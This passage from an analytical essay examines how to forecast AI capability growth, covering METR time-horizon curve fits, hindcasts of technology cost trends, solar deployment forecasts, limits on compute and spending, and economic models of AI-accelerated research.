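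Ge and colleagues support this model with a theorem about multiplying S-curves, but the rise it describes is less steady than "exponential" suggests. The growth rate of a product, measured as its slope on a logarithmic axis, is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. Each S-curve's growth rate always falls, so the growth rate of a plain product of S-curves never rises. In their simplified case with equal parts, a product of ten S-curves starts at ten times the growth rate of one part and loses about a tenth of that initial rate each time a part levels off.

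If time horizons have grown faster since 2024, a fixed set of S-curves multiplied together can't explain it, so the product must have gained a new component. In the fitted model this component is reasoning, which is absent from the early models and later multiplies the contribution of base ability. The theorem is a reason to look for new components whenever growth speeds up.

It also leads to the paper's most durable claim, that progress will plateau unless there are new breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning. The later models don't refute this, but it is hard to test because anyone can explain continued growth by naming another breakthrough after the fact. To turn the claim into a forecast, its supporters would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how much more growth existing methods can deliver.

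Multiplying the contributions of the base model and reasoning is plausible because reasoning depends on a strong base model. But if better reasoning also helps developers build better base models, the two parts are not separate S-curves with fixed inflection points. Ge and colleagues agree that the multiplicative assumption needs much more validation.

### Four curves through the same data

A more careful analysis fits the task results and the trend together, so that uncertainty about each AI model carries over into the forecast. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, did this with a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior assumptions about the parameters. It assigns each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a person takes to do the task, but tasks that take the same time can differ in difficulty.

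Moss then tried four curves for how ability grows with release date. Ability corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. The saturating curve is an S-curve in ability, unlike Ge and colleagues' S-curve, which is in the time horizon itself. The dates below are Moss's averages for when the 50% time horizon reaches each length, with 95% intervals in brackets.

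| Growth in ability | Growth in the time horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031–Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Superexponential | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Superexponential, as fitted | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

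All four curves fit about equally well. They differ by at most about six points on a standard score for predicting left-out results, and their predicted success rates are almost equally accurate. Yet the linear and quadratic curves reach the first threshold 10 months apart and the second 31 months apart. Moss associates the second threshold with the group AI Futures' forecast of automated coding. The saturating curve rarely reaches either threshold.

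The intervals don't show this disagreement, because each is calculated as if its own curve were correct. The linear curve's interval for 125 years begins in June 2031, a year and a half after the quadratic curve's average date. A forecaster who reports only one row will seem much more certain than the data justify. Moss notes that each interval is also too narrow, because the model treats the human task times as exact.

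Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date barely moved from the prior assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. If such a fit to these data gives a precise date, the precision may come from the modeler's own assumptions.

#### METR's replies about the earlier data

Moss originally used only the models in METR's newer data set. A METR researcher replied that METR had results going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the curves would probably fit those results badly. He guessed that the linear curve and a power law with slight acceleration would fit the whole period best.

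Moss refitted all four curves to the combined data. The scores were even closer, differing by at most about three points, so adding the older results didn't make clear which curve fits best. The combined data also had a kink that no single smooth curve followed well, at about the point where the newer data set begins. Moss thinks it is probably better to leave the older models out.

The kink could also be a trend break between two exponentials, as in Nordhaus's computing data, but Moss didn't fit this fifth possibility. After such a break, growth could continue at the new rate, which is a doubling every 4.3 months in Moss's linear fit.

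Opus 4.6, which came out after Moss's data ended, barely helps distinguish a single break from continuing acceleration. Exponential growth at that rate from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours would reach about 8 hours by February 2026. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but its interval of 5 to 66 hours is consistent with both steady growth and considerable acceleration.

#### Disagreements about level

Moss and METR disagreed more sharply about the 80% time horizon. For the newest model in the original analysis, apparently Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes. Moss's model gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only about 5 minutes for a task picked at random, because some tasks are far harder for AI than is typical for their length. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's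 figure was low because it included noise from tasks whose human completion times were only estimates.

These figures differ by a factor of more than 20, but the forecast dates move less than that suggests. In Moss's linear model, switching from average to random tasks delays a one-month horizon at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030. In the quadratic model, the delay is 11 months. For the 125-year threshold, the choice between the linear and quadratic curves affects the date more than the choice between the two definitions.

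#### Bends that come from the tasks

A forecaster also has to check how task length relates to difficulty before reading a bend in the trend as a change in AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so time horizons should rise quickly through that range and then slow down even if ability improves steadily.

METR's published series shows little of this, because its method assumes a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of ability, after rescaling, almost coincide with METR's time horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length. If so, its straight line is better evidence of the pace of improvement than of when AI will manage a month-long task.

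The same problem could return with longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the current suite's relationship between task length and difficulty to hold beyond 30 hours, since difficulty could rise more steeply with length or level off again. If the trend bends where new tasks enter the series, a forecaster should first compare models on the old and new tasks where both still give usable results.

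## Testing forecasting methods on past data

When several curves fit the same data about equally well, a forecaster can check which of them would have made the best predictions. A hindcast does this with past data:

1. Cut the series at a past date and hide everything after it.
2. Fit the curve to the data that remain.
3. Predict the hidden values.
4. Score the predictions, usually by the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual values, so that a forecast twice too high counts the same as one half the true value.
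5. Move the cut forward and repeat until the data run out.

A curve with many parameters can fit past data closely by fitting the noise. That doesn't help in a hindcast, because the later data used to test the curve has different noise.

Each forecast in the table extends METR's time horizons from the latest model before the cutoff, at the growth rate between GPT-4 and that model.

| Data up to | Doubling time so far | Forecast for | Predicted | Measured | Measured ÷ predicted |
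|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 27 months | February 2025 | 6 minutes | 60 minutes | 9.5 |
| February 2025 | 5.6 months | August 2025 | 2.1 hours | 3.6 hours | 1.7 |
| April 2025 | 4.9 months | November 2025 | 5.4 hours | 5.3 hours | 0.98 |
| August 2025 | 4.9 months | February 2026 | 8.4 hours | 12.0 hours | 1.4 |

The forecasts are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and most of that error comes from the first forecast. Growth sped up after May 2024, and the two earlier models gave no sign that it would.

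Using METR's seven-month doubling time at every cut gives the same average miss. But METR estimated that figure from data up to 2025, so the first forecast would rely on information nobody had in May 2024. Such leaks make a method look better than it would have been at the time. Four forecasts of one series are also too few to judge a method, which is why researchers pool many technologies.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

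Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran hindcasts on the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and beer. Each series covered 10 to 39 years. They compared six proposed laws:

- Moore's law, in a general form: cost falls by a constant percentage each year.
- Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft: cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.
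- Wright's law with a delay of one year.
- Goddard's law: cost depends on annual production, so progress comes from economies of scale.
- Nordhaus's law, which combines time and cumulative production.
- The law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, which combines annual and cumulative production.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short horizons. Nordhaus's law fitted the known data well but forecast so erratically that the team dropped it from the comparison. The other combined law did poorly over long horizons, and the team also attributes this to its extra parameter.

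Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Nagy and colleagues, for example, used data up to 2009 to predict that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error that gives a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error grows from a factor of two to a factor of about five in that decade. These ranges show the typical error, so a much larger miss would not be surprising.

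Moore's and Wright's laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows at a rate r and cost falls at a rate c, then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −c/r, which is Wright's law. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), includes data on solar modules. Their cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year and their prices fell at 0.121, so c/r is 0.38. Estimating Wright's law directly gives the same exponent. Prices therefore fell about 23% with each doubling of cumulative production.

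Lafond and colleagues tested both laws on 51 technologies and again found Wright's only slightly more accurate. Even that small lead overstates its advantage in practice, because they used actual future production to make its forecasts. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, which adds another source of error.

Wright's law and Moore's law would be easier to tell apart if production fluctuated more. Cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out good and bad years and rises almost steadily over time. The difference matters for policy because, if making more of a product causes its cost to fall, a subsidy that raises production will make it cheaper sooner, whereas under Moore's law the subsidy has no effect on cost. The correlation between production and cost alone can't show that production causes the decline, since lower prices also increase sales.

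These results explain why extrapolation at a constant rate is hard to beat. It needs only one growth rate, which can be estimated from a short, noisy series. Estimating how the rate is changing takes more data, and any error in that estimate causes a forecast error that grows quickly the further ahead the forecast goes. A good record for constant-rate forecasts therefore doesn't prove that growth rates are constant.

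### How the error grows with distance

A forecast needs a range as well as a central value. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one from a simple model, a random walk with drift. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year it changes by

y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t,

where μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent: a price that falls unusually far in one year doesn't tend to return to the old trend line. Next year's change starts from the new price.

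The forecaster has m yearly changes on record and estimates the drift by their average. To forecast τ years ahead, they start from the latest value and add τ times that average. The forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- The next τ years bring new shocks, each with variance K². Together they contribute τK².
- The estimated drift is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and contributes τ²K²/m.

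The two errors are independent because they come from different years, so their variances add up:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m).

A longer record shrinks the second term but not the first. The two terms are equal when the forecast looks as many years ahead as the record covers. For a ten-year forecast, the typical error is 5.5K with a record of five yearly changes and 3.6K with 33. It would still be 3.2K with an infinitely long record.

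Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only six years of data, which let them make over 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size.

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" attributes the larger-than-expected forecast errors to persistence, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Its model therefore carries a share θ of each year's shock over into the next year's change. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors, but the average estimated from the individual technologies was only about 0.25, so the higher value may also be making up for other faults in the model.

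Longer records gave better forecasts, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest record that could be tested widely. If growth rates had often changed permanently, shorter records would have done better because they leave out outdated data. In these series, at least, trend breaks were not common or large enough to make old data useless.

### A ten-year band for solar modules

In 2013, solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to estimate the drift at −0.10 a year and K at 0.15. These figures are enough to forecast the cost in 2023.

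The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10), or $0.30. Without persistence, the error variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33), which gives a standard deviation of 0.54 on the logarithmic scale. A 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, a factor of e^1.06 = 2.9, so it runs from $0.10 to $0.87.

With persistence, the error variance becomes

K² × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

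For θ = 0.63, the standard deviation rises to 0.73 and the factor to 4.2. The band now runs from $0.07 to $1.26, and the chance that modules would cost more in 2023 than in 2013 is about 8%.

The top of this band is 17 times the bottom, even though the technology has a 33-year record of falling prices. A band calculated only from the scatter around a fitted trend line would be much narrower, because that method assumes every shock is temporary.

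### Whether cost records are a guide to AI

These studies are the best evidence on how well trend extrapolation works, but there are several reasons not to apply their error rates to AI capability.

The datasets overrepresent technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data, which excludes products that failed quickly. Lafond and colleagues warn that their sample, drawn from published examples, is probably strongly biased. The hindcasts therefore measure how well forecasts do for technologies that kept improving, but forecasters can't know in advance which technologies will.

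Cost data also have more stable units than measures of AI capability. A watt of solar capacity meant much the same in 1980 and 2013, while an AI capability score depends on the tasks in the test. Some cost data are still hard to compare over time, since a modern television is a better product than an early one.

AI is also improving faster than any technology in the sample. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology, halved about every 10 months, and that of transistors about every 17, while AI time horizons have doubled every four to seven months. Faster technologies had larger shocks, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A seven-month doubling would imply a K of about 0.92, so a typical shock would change the result by a factor of 2.5 in one year. This extrapolates well beyond the data, but it is a reason not to use the solar band's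 width for AI.

The AI record is short. METR's series starts in 2019, and if growth changed pace in 2024, only about two years of data reflect the current rate. Under the formula, a five-year forecast has a typical error of 2.9K with seven yearly changes on record and 4.2K with two. Deciding whether the trend broke therefore affects the width of the forecast band as well as its slope.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

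In April 2026, Epoch AI used hindcasts to test whether AI progress had sped up. It used four measures:

- The ECI.
- The logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon.
- A mathematics index that combines several benchmarks, including FrontierMath.
- An index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves, with y as the score and t as time:

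| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | y = a + bt, with its own a and b for each group |
| Straight line with at most one bend | Chosen by a statistical score that penalizes the bend |
| Line with logarithmic acceleration | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
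| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

On the second measure, which is already a logarithm, the exponential curve means that the time horizon itself grows far faster than exponentially.

Each test began with a small training set that gave every curve at least four or five points. This first training set ended in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. The researchers fitted the curves, predicted all later scores, added one more observation to the training set and repeated the process. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors on scores from the six months after each training set ended. That period is long enough to test real forecasting and still leaves scores to check the predictions against.

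They also prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of models can create a trend. One version kept only record-setting models and another kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, so that a burst of releases wouldn't count as faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

#### What the test found

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

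The curve that performed best in these tests has two constant rates of improvement, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models. Since the leading models now use reasoning, its forecast is a straight line through the reasoning models. For time horizons, the forecast doubling time is shorter than it was before 2024 but stays constant.

The test is weaker evidence on that last point. Several curves that bend upwards also performed well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. The researchers checked how stable the ranking was by removing single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, and seeing whether another curve took first place. They describe this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

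The split between reasoning models and other models also relies on hindsight. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, so nobody forecasting in January of that year could have known to draw a second trend line. The hindcast shows that the split describes the change well once reasoning models exist, but not that a forecaster could have predicted the change or can predict the next one.

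The test also doesn't show that reasoning caused the speed-up. Developers began using more computation to produce each answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time. WeirdML might have helped separate these explanations, since recent training has not focused on working with so few attempts and no tools. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might not reveal a break even if there was one.

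A six-month scoring distance also says little about forecasts for 2030, by which time the curves could be far apart.

### Early and late calls of saturation

Forecasters can err by predicting that a trend will flatten sooner than it does or by extrapolating its growth for too long. The table shows examples of both.

| Trend | Forecast or extrapolation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| *Flattening too early* | | |
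| Solar installations, 2018 scenario | Near 100 GW a year, declining to 2035 | 664 GW in 2025 |
| Solar installations, 2022 net-zero scenario | Peak of 657 GW a year in 2040 | 664 GW in 2025 |
| Birth rates in countries where they were falling | Decline soon levels off | Decline continued for years |
| *Growth for too long* | | |
| Airspeed record, at its 1945–1976 growth rate | About 28,000 km/h in 2026 | About 3,500 km/h, the same as in 1976 |
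| Solar's share of world energy, at its 1983–2013 growth rate | 20% in 2027 | About 4% in 2025 |

#### Solar power and birth rates

The solar scenarios come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Governments and companies use its yearly *World Energy Outlook* for planning. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) describes that year's main scenario, in which the pace of new installations declined steadily until 2035. The actual figure for 2025 comes from pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

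The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey examines the pattern in an undated blog post, *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Each year, the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected little or no further growth. The scenario assumes roughly constant policies and isn't a prediction of what governments will do. Koomey replies that if policy had caused the earlier growth, keeping the same policies should have kept installations growing. The price of solar modules had also fallen by 20–25% with every doubling of cumulative production, so even flat installations would have made solar cheaper and more attractive. He suspects that the IEA's model assumed a limit on the share of wind and solar power.

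The IEA also underestimated growth over much shorter periods. According to Carbon Brief's *Exceptional new normal* (2021), it raised its forecast of 2021 wind and solar additions by nearly 40% within a year, after the pandemic did less damage than the agency had expected.

However, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* overstates the steadiness of solar deployment when it says the growth rate is the same every year. RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026) reports that growth in yearly installations fell from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The industry group SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall 8% in 2026, to 612 GW. The next table uses these figures to compare two simple rules for predicting one year ahead.

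| Year | Installations (GW) | Forecast: same as last year | Forecast: same growth rate as last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 595 | 452 (24% too low) | 836 (41% too high) |
| 2025 | 664 | 595 (10% too low) | 783 (18% too high) |
| 2026 | 612 (expected) | 664 (8% too high) | 741 (21% too high) |

The rule that failed badly after 2018 has done better than constant growth in each of these years. This is partly because one year's growth rate is a poor estimate, especially after a year as unusual as 2023. But solar installations have also slowed, and a forecaster who remembers only the IEA's mistakes might miss the slowdown.

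Other analysts also expect solar additions to fall in 2026. Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025) reports that the research firm BNEF forecast 649 GW and called the fall the first in records going back to 2000. In Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026), GlobalData calls it the first since 2018, so the two firms disagree about whether annual additions have fallen before.

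SolarPower Europe expects growth to resume in 2027 and reach 864 GW a year by 2030. The IEA's latest forecast is for 3.6 TW of new solar between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). If that covers six full years, it averages 600 GW a year, so the agency is again projecting no growth from the current level. It may be right this time, but anyone who predicts flattening every year will eventually be right, so a track record has to count every forecast.

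The case against the United Nations' birth-rate projections is less precise. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* considers only countries with declining birth rates. It also says that South Korea's rate may have flattened in the past year. Choosing countries where the decline continued makes predictions of levelling off look worse than they would across all countries.

#### Aircraft speed and solar's share of energy

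The airspeed record grew through several generations of engine, much like Kurzweil's series of S-curves. It rose from about 975 km/h in 1945, set by a Gloster Meteor jet, to about 3,530 km/h in 1976, set by a Lockheed SR-71, or about 4% a year. At that rate, the record would now be close to the speed of a satellite in low orbit, but no one has broken it in 50 years. The post attributes this partly to the limits of the last engine type and partly to a lack of economic and political reasons to develop a faster one.

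Nobody in the post actually forecast 28,000 km/h, so the aircraft example shows how a rule would have failed and is not part of anyone's track record. Solar power offers a documented extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, while total energy consumption grew by 2.6%. Solar supplied about 0.22% of the total, so they solved

0.0022 × 1.425^t = 0.2 × 1.026^t

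and got t = 13.7 years, which puts solar at 20% of world energy in 2027.

That calculation implies a share of roughly 10% by 2025. Solar supplied 9% of the world's electricity that year. Electricity accounts for about 40% of primary energy by Farmer and Lafond's figure, so solar's share of primary energy was nearer 4%. Reaching 20% in 2027 would require a fivefold rise in two years.

They presented the date as a simple extrapolation with the usual caveats, and warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. They also compared it with an ambitious IEA scenario in which solar reached 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar's share rose from about 3% in 2020 to 9% in 2025, so it could pass 16% decades before 2050. The constant-rate extrapolation overestimated solar's growth, while the IEA scenario seems to have underestimated it.

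### Famous failures are a selected sample

People remember forecasts that failed in a striking way, such as the IEA's solar scenarios, the S-curve fitted to AI time horizons and the 1960 population hyperbola. A list of them can't show how often each kind of mistake occurs.

A fairer test chooses the forecasts before looking at the results. In a column for pv magazine, Lopez, Keiner and Breyer describe a review of IEA forecasts that comes closer to this. They checked the outlooks published from 1993 to 2022 and found that the agency badly underestimated solar and wind power but was largely accurate about total energy demand. Judging the IEA by its solar forecasts alone would therefore understate its overall accuracy.

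Tsai and colleagues narrowed 5,498 search results to their 25 studies and note that no forecasting method is generally accepted as superior.

Farmer and Lafond tested constant-rate forecasts on past data for 53 technologies. Because they scored every forecast their data allowed, their results come closest to showing whether these forecasts more often overestimate or underestimate progress. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias in either direction. Beyond that, progress tended to be slower than predicted, although fewer technologies had records long enough to test. The sample excluded technologies that had not improved, so the overestimation may well be larger across all technologies.

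## Forecasting from the causes of a trend

Hindcasts measure how far trends usually differ from their extrapolations. They give little warning that a particular trend is about to change course, because the cause often lies outside the series. Ho and colleagues warn of this limitation in their projection of AI capability to 2028, which leaves out the drivers of the trend and so would miss a slowdown in any of them. A causal forecast splits the trend into its drivers, projects each one and combines the projections.

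### Splitting growth into parts

The simplest approach is to split growth in effective compute into its three parts. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, based on annual growth of about 1.5-fold in computation per dollar, 2.5-fold in spending on hardware and 3-fold in algorithmic efficiency (how little computation a given level of performance requires). These factors multiply to 11.25. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contribute 45% of the growth, spending 38% and cheaper computation 17%.

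AI capability scores have risen roughly in line with the logarithm of computing, and the logarithm of the time horizon has risen with capability. A forecaster can therefore estimate how a change in one driver would affect the time horizon. The table assumes that the time horizon doubles every four months when all three drivers grow at the rates above.

| Scenario | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time-horizon doubling time |
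|---|---|---|
| All three continue | 11-fold | 4 months |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5-fold | 6.4 months |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year | 2.3-fold | 12 months |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms improve twice as fast (9-fold a year) | 13.5-fold | 3.7 months |

Whether the line will bend then depends on how long spending can keep growing and whether algorithmic progress will slow down or speed up when that growth stops.

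### Limits and when they would bind

The time until a driver reaches a limit depends on its growth rate and the room it has left:

years left = ln(limit / present level) / ln(yearly growth factor).

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects growth rates for most of the drivers. The table combines these rates with those from Genewein and colleagues and shows when each driver would reach ten times its late-2026 level.

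| Driver | Recent yearly growth | Nearest limit | Date of tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for the largest training runs | 4- to 5-fold | Spending, chips and electricity | Mid-2028 |
| Total capacity of AI chips | 3.3-fold | Manufacturing | Late 2028 |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5-fold | Investors, then the size of the economy | Mid-2029 |
| Electricity for AI | 2.2-fold (implied) | Power supply and local consent | Late 2029 |
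| Computation per dollar | 1.5-fold | Chip technology | Mid-2032 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold (estimates up to 10-fold) | Experiments and data | Late 2027 to late 2028 |
| Staff at leading laboratories | 2- to 3-fold | Supply of skilled researchers | Late 2028 to early 2030 |
| Data | Unknown | High-quality examples of hard tasks | Unknown |

These dates show when each driver would reach its limit if that limit were ten times the present level. If the limit were a hundred times the present level, each driver would take twice as long to reach it. The rows also overlap, because spending and computation per dollar together determine how much computing a developer can buy, and the tightest limit restricts the other drivers.

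The limit on spending is the easiest to estimate. Suppose, as a round figure for illustration, that spending on AI hardware equals 0.5% of world output in late 2026. If that spending grows 2.5-fold a year and the economy grows 3%, the share reaches 5% in mid-2029 and half of world output in early 2032. Spending cannot keep growing at this rate past the early 2030s unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

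The electricity figure assumes that chips become more energy-efficient as fast as they become cheaper. The limit on electricity is partly political. According to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Forecasters can't date a slowdown in training data because laboratories publish almost nothing about how much they buy or produce. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They think better filtering of existing text was probably a one-time gain, but that AI systems might help produce new training tasks. Genewein and colleagues also expect that models could learn from data they generate through practice.

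Inference, the computing used to run AI models, has also become a research input. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth rate can't continue for long, because a share can't exceed 100%.

### The case for a slowdown from 2027

Funding could run short well before AI takes up several per cent of world output. Cunningham and colleagues note that the laboratories fund most of their spending from outside investment rather than revenue. If investors decided in 2027 that revenue was not catching up, spending growth could stop soon afterwards. The economist Basil Halperin, one of the paper's co-authors, also worries that productivity may grow too slowly to support continued investment in AI research.

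Slower growth in computing could also slow algorithmic progress. The paper reports estimates by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency in the initial stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many improvements therefore help only in larger training runs. If training runs stopped growing and algorithmic progress fell to the small-model rate, the time-horizon doubling time would rise from four months to a year, as shown in the third row of the first table.

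The strongest reply is that AI is already speeding up algorithmic progress. METR's November 2026 assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If AI doubled the rate of algorithmic progress everywhere, it would more than offset a complete halt to spending growth. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data for the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

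The speed-up happened while Anthropic's computing power was still growing, so it doesn't show that AI-assisted research would keep its pace without new chips for experiments. Arithmetic makes a slowdown in spending almost unavoidable by the early 2030s, but one that starts in 2027 would depend mainly on investors, whose decisions are much harder to forecast.

### When AI speeds up its own development

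In a feedback loop, better AI does more of the research that produces the next AI. Economists describe such loops with an equation that Charles Jones developed for technology in general:

A′ = cR^λA^(1 − β).

A is AI ability (in Cunningham and colleagues' version, algorithmic efficiency), A′ is the amount it gains per unit of time, R is research input and c is a constant. The two exponents have opposite effects:

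- λ (lambda) measures how much additional research helps. Doubling R multiplies progress by 2^λ. If λ is below 1, twice the research produces less than twice the progress, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how fast new improvements get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the growth rate that a fixed amount of research can produce falls by a factor of 2^β.

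If AI does the research, R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate A′/A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The table shows an accelerating, a steady and a slowing case, each with a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| Doubling | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
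| Second | 9.7 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Third | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Fourth | 6.4 | 12 | 22.4 |
| Fifth | 5.2 | 12 | 27.6 |
| Total | 41 months | 60 months | 95 months |

The accelerating case is hyperbolic and reaches infinity after 64 months. Fully automating AI research is not enough to produce an explosion, though. In the slowing case, AI also does all the research and never stops improving, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and this outweighs the help it gives the researchers.

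Cunningham and colleagues call growth "self-sustaining acceleration" if the growth rate would keep rising even without outside increases in human labour or computing. This is a stricter standard than either AI speeding up research or steady exponential growth. The acceleration can be temporary, because λ and β can change.

### Human work and scarce computing

The assumption that research input grows in proportion to AI ability is strong. If R instead grows as A^s, with s below 1, growth accelerates only when sλ is greater than β. In the accelerating case above, s would have to exceed 0.625.

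Spending gives a rough estimate of s. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending indicates how strongly research effort responds to that input. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that about a third of the cost of developing models went to researchers' pay. If AI improved only the researchers' part of the work, s would be about a third, and the accelerating case would become one in which each doubling takes 18% longer than the last.

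Computing makes up most of the other inputs. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training. If every new idea needs its own large experiment, a million AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. If they can choose experiments better or learn more from small ones, computing would limit them less. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

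Human work can be a bottleneck in the same way. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a discussion of a post by METR's Thomas Kwa about such figures, one commenter considered a strict limit. If coding used to take half of researchers' time and the other work can't go any faster, quicker coding can at most double the output of code. An eightfold rise means the limit isn't that strict, or that much of the extra code adds little to research. Another commenter says teams can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

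AI may also speed up only some parts of model development. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed for training, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total computing needed falls to 55% of its original level, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. The overall gain can never exceed a factor of two, however efficient AI makes that process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and its early stage would look like a lasting acceleration on a chart.

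*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an autonomous agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging ones. The comparison fits the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, on which METR tested six AI models. People had already made 82 improvements, which together made training 33 times as fast, and had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

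*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers the time needed to train each new system as another possible bottleneck. In the accelerating case above, the eighth doubling would take less than three months. A developer whose training runs take three months would have to shorten them or improve models between runs.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

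Cunningham and colleagues turned the theory into a test that uses the ECI, Epoch AI's capability index. The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The return to research, which equals λ/β. When growth is steady, it is also the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research input. Both roughly tripled each year, so the paper uses a value of 1.
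- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. The ECI rises by about 6.5 points when the logarithm of computing rises by 1, and the paper assumes that efficiency has the same effect.
- The response of research effort to capability, for which there is almost no direct evidence.

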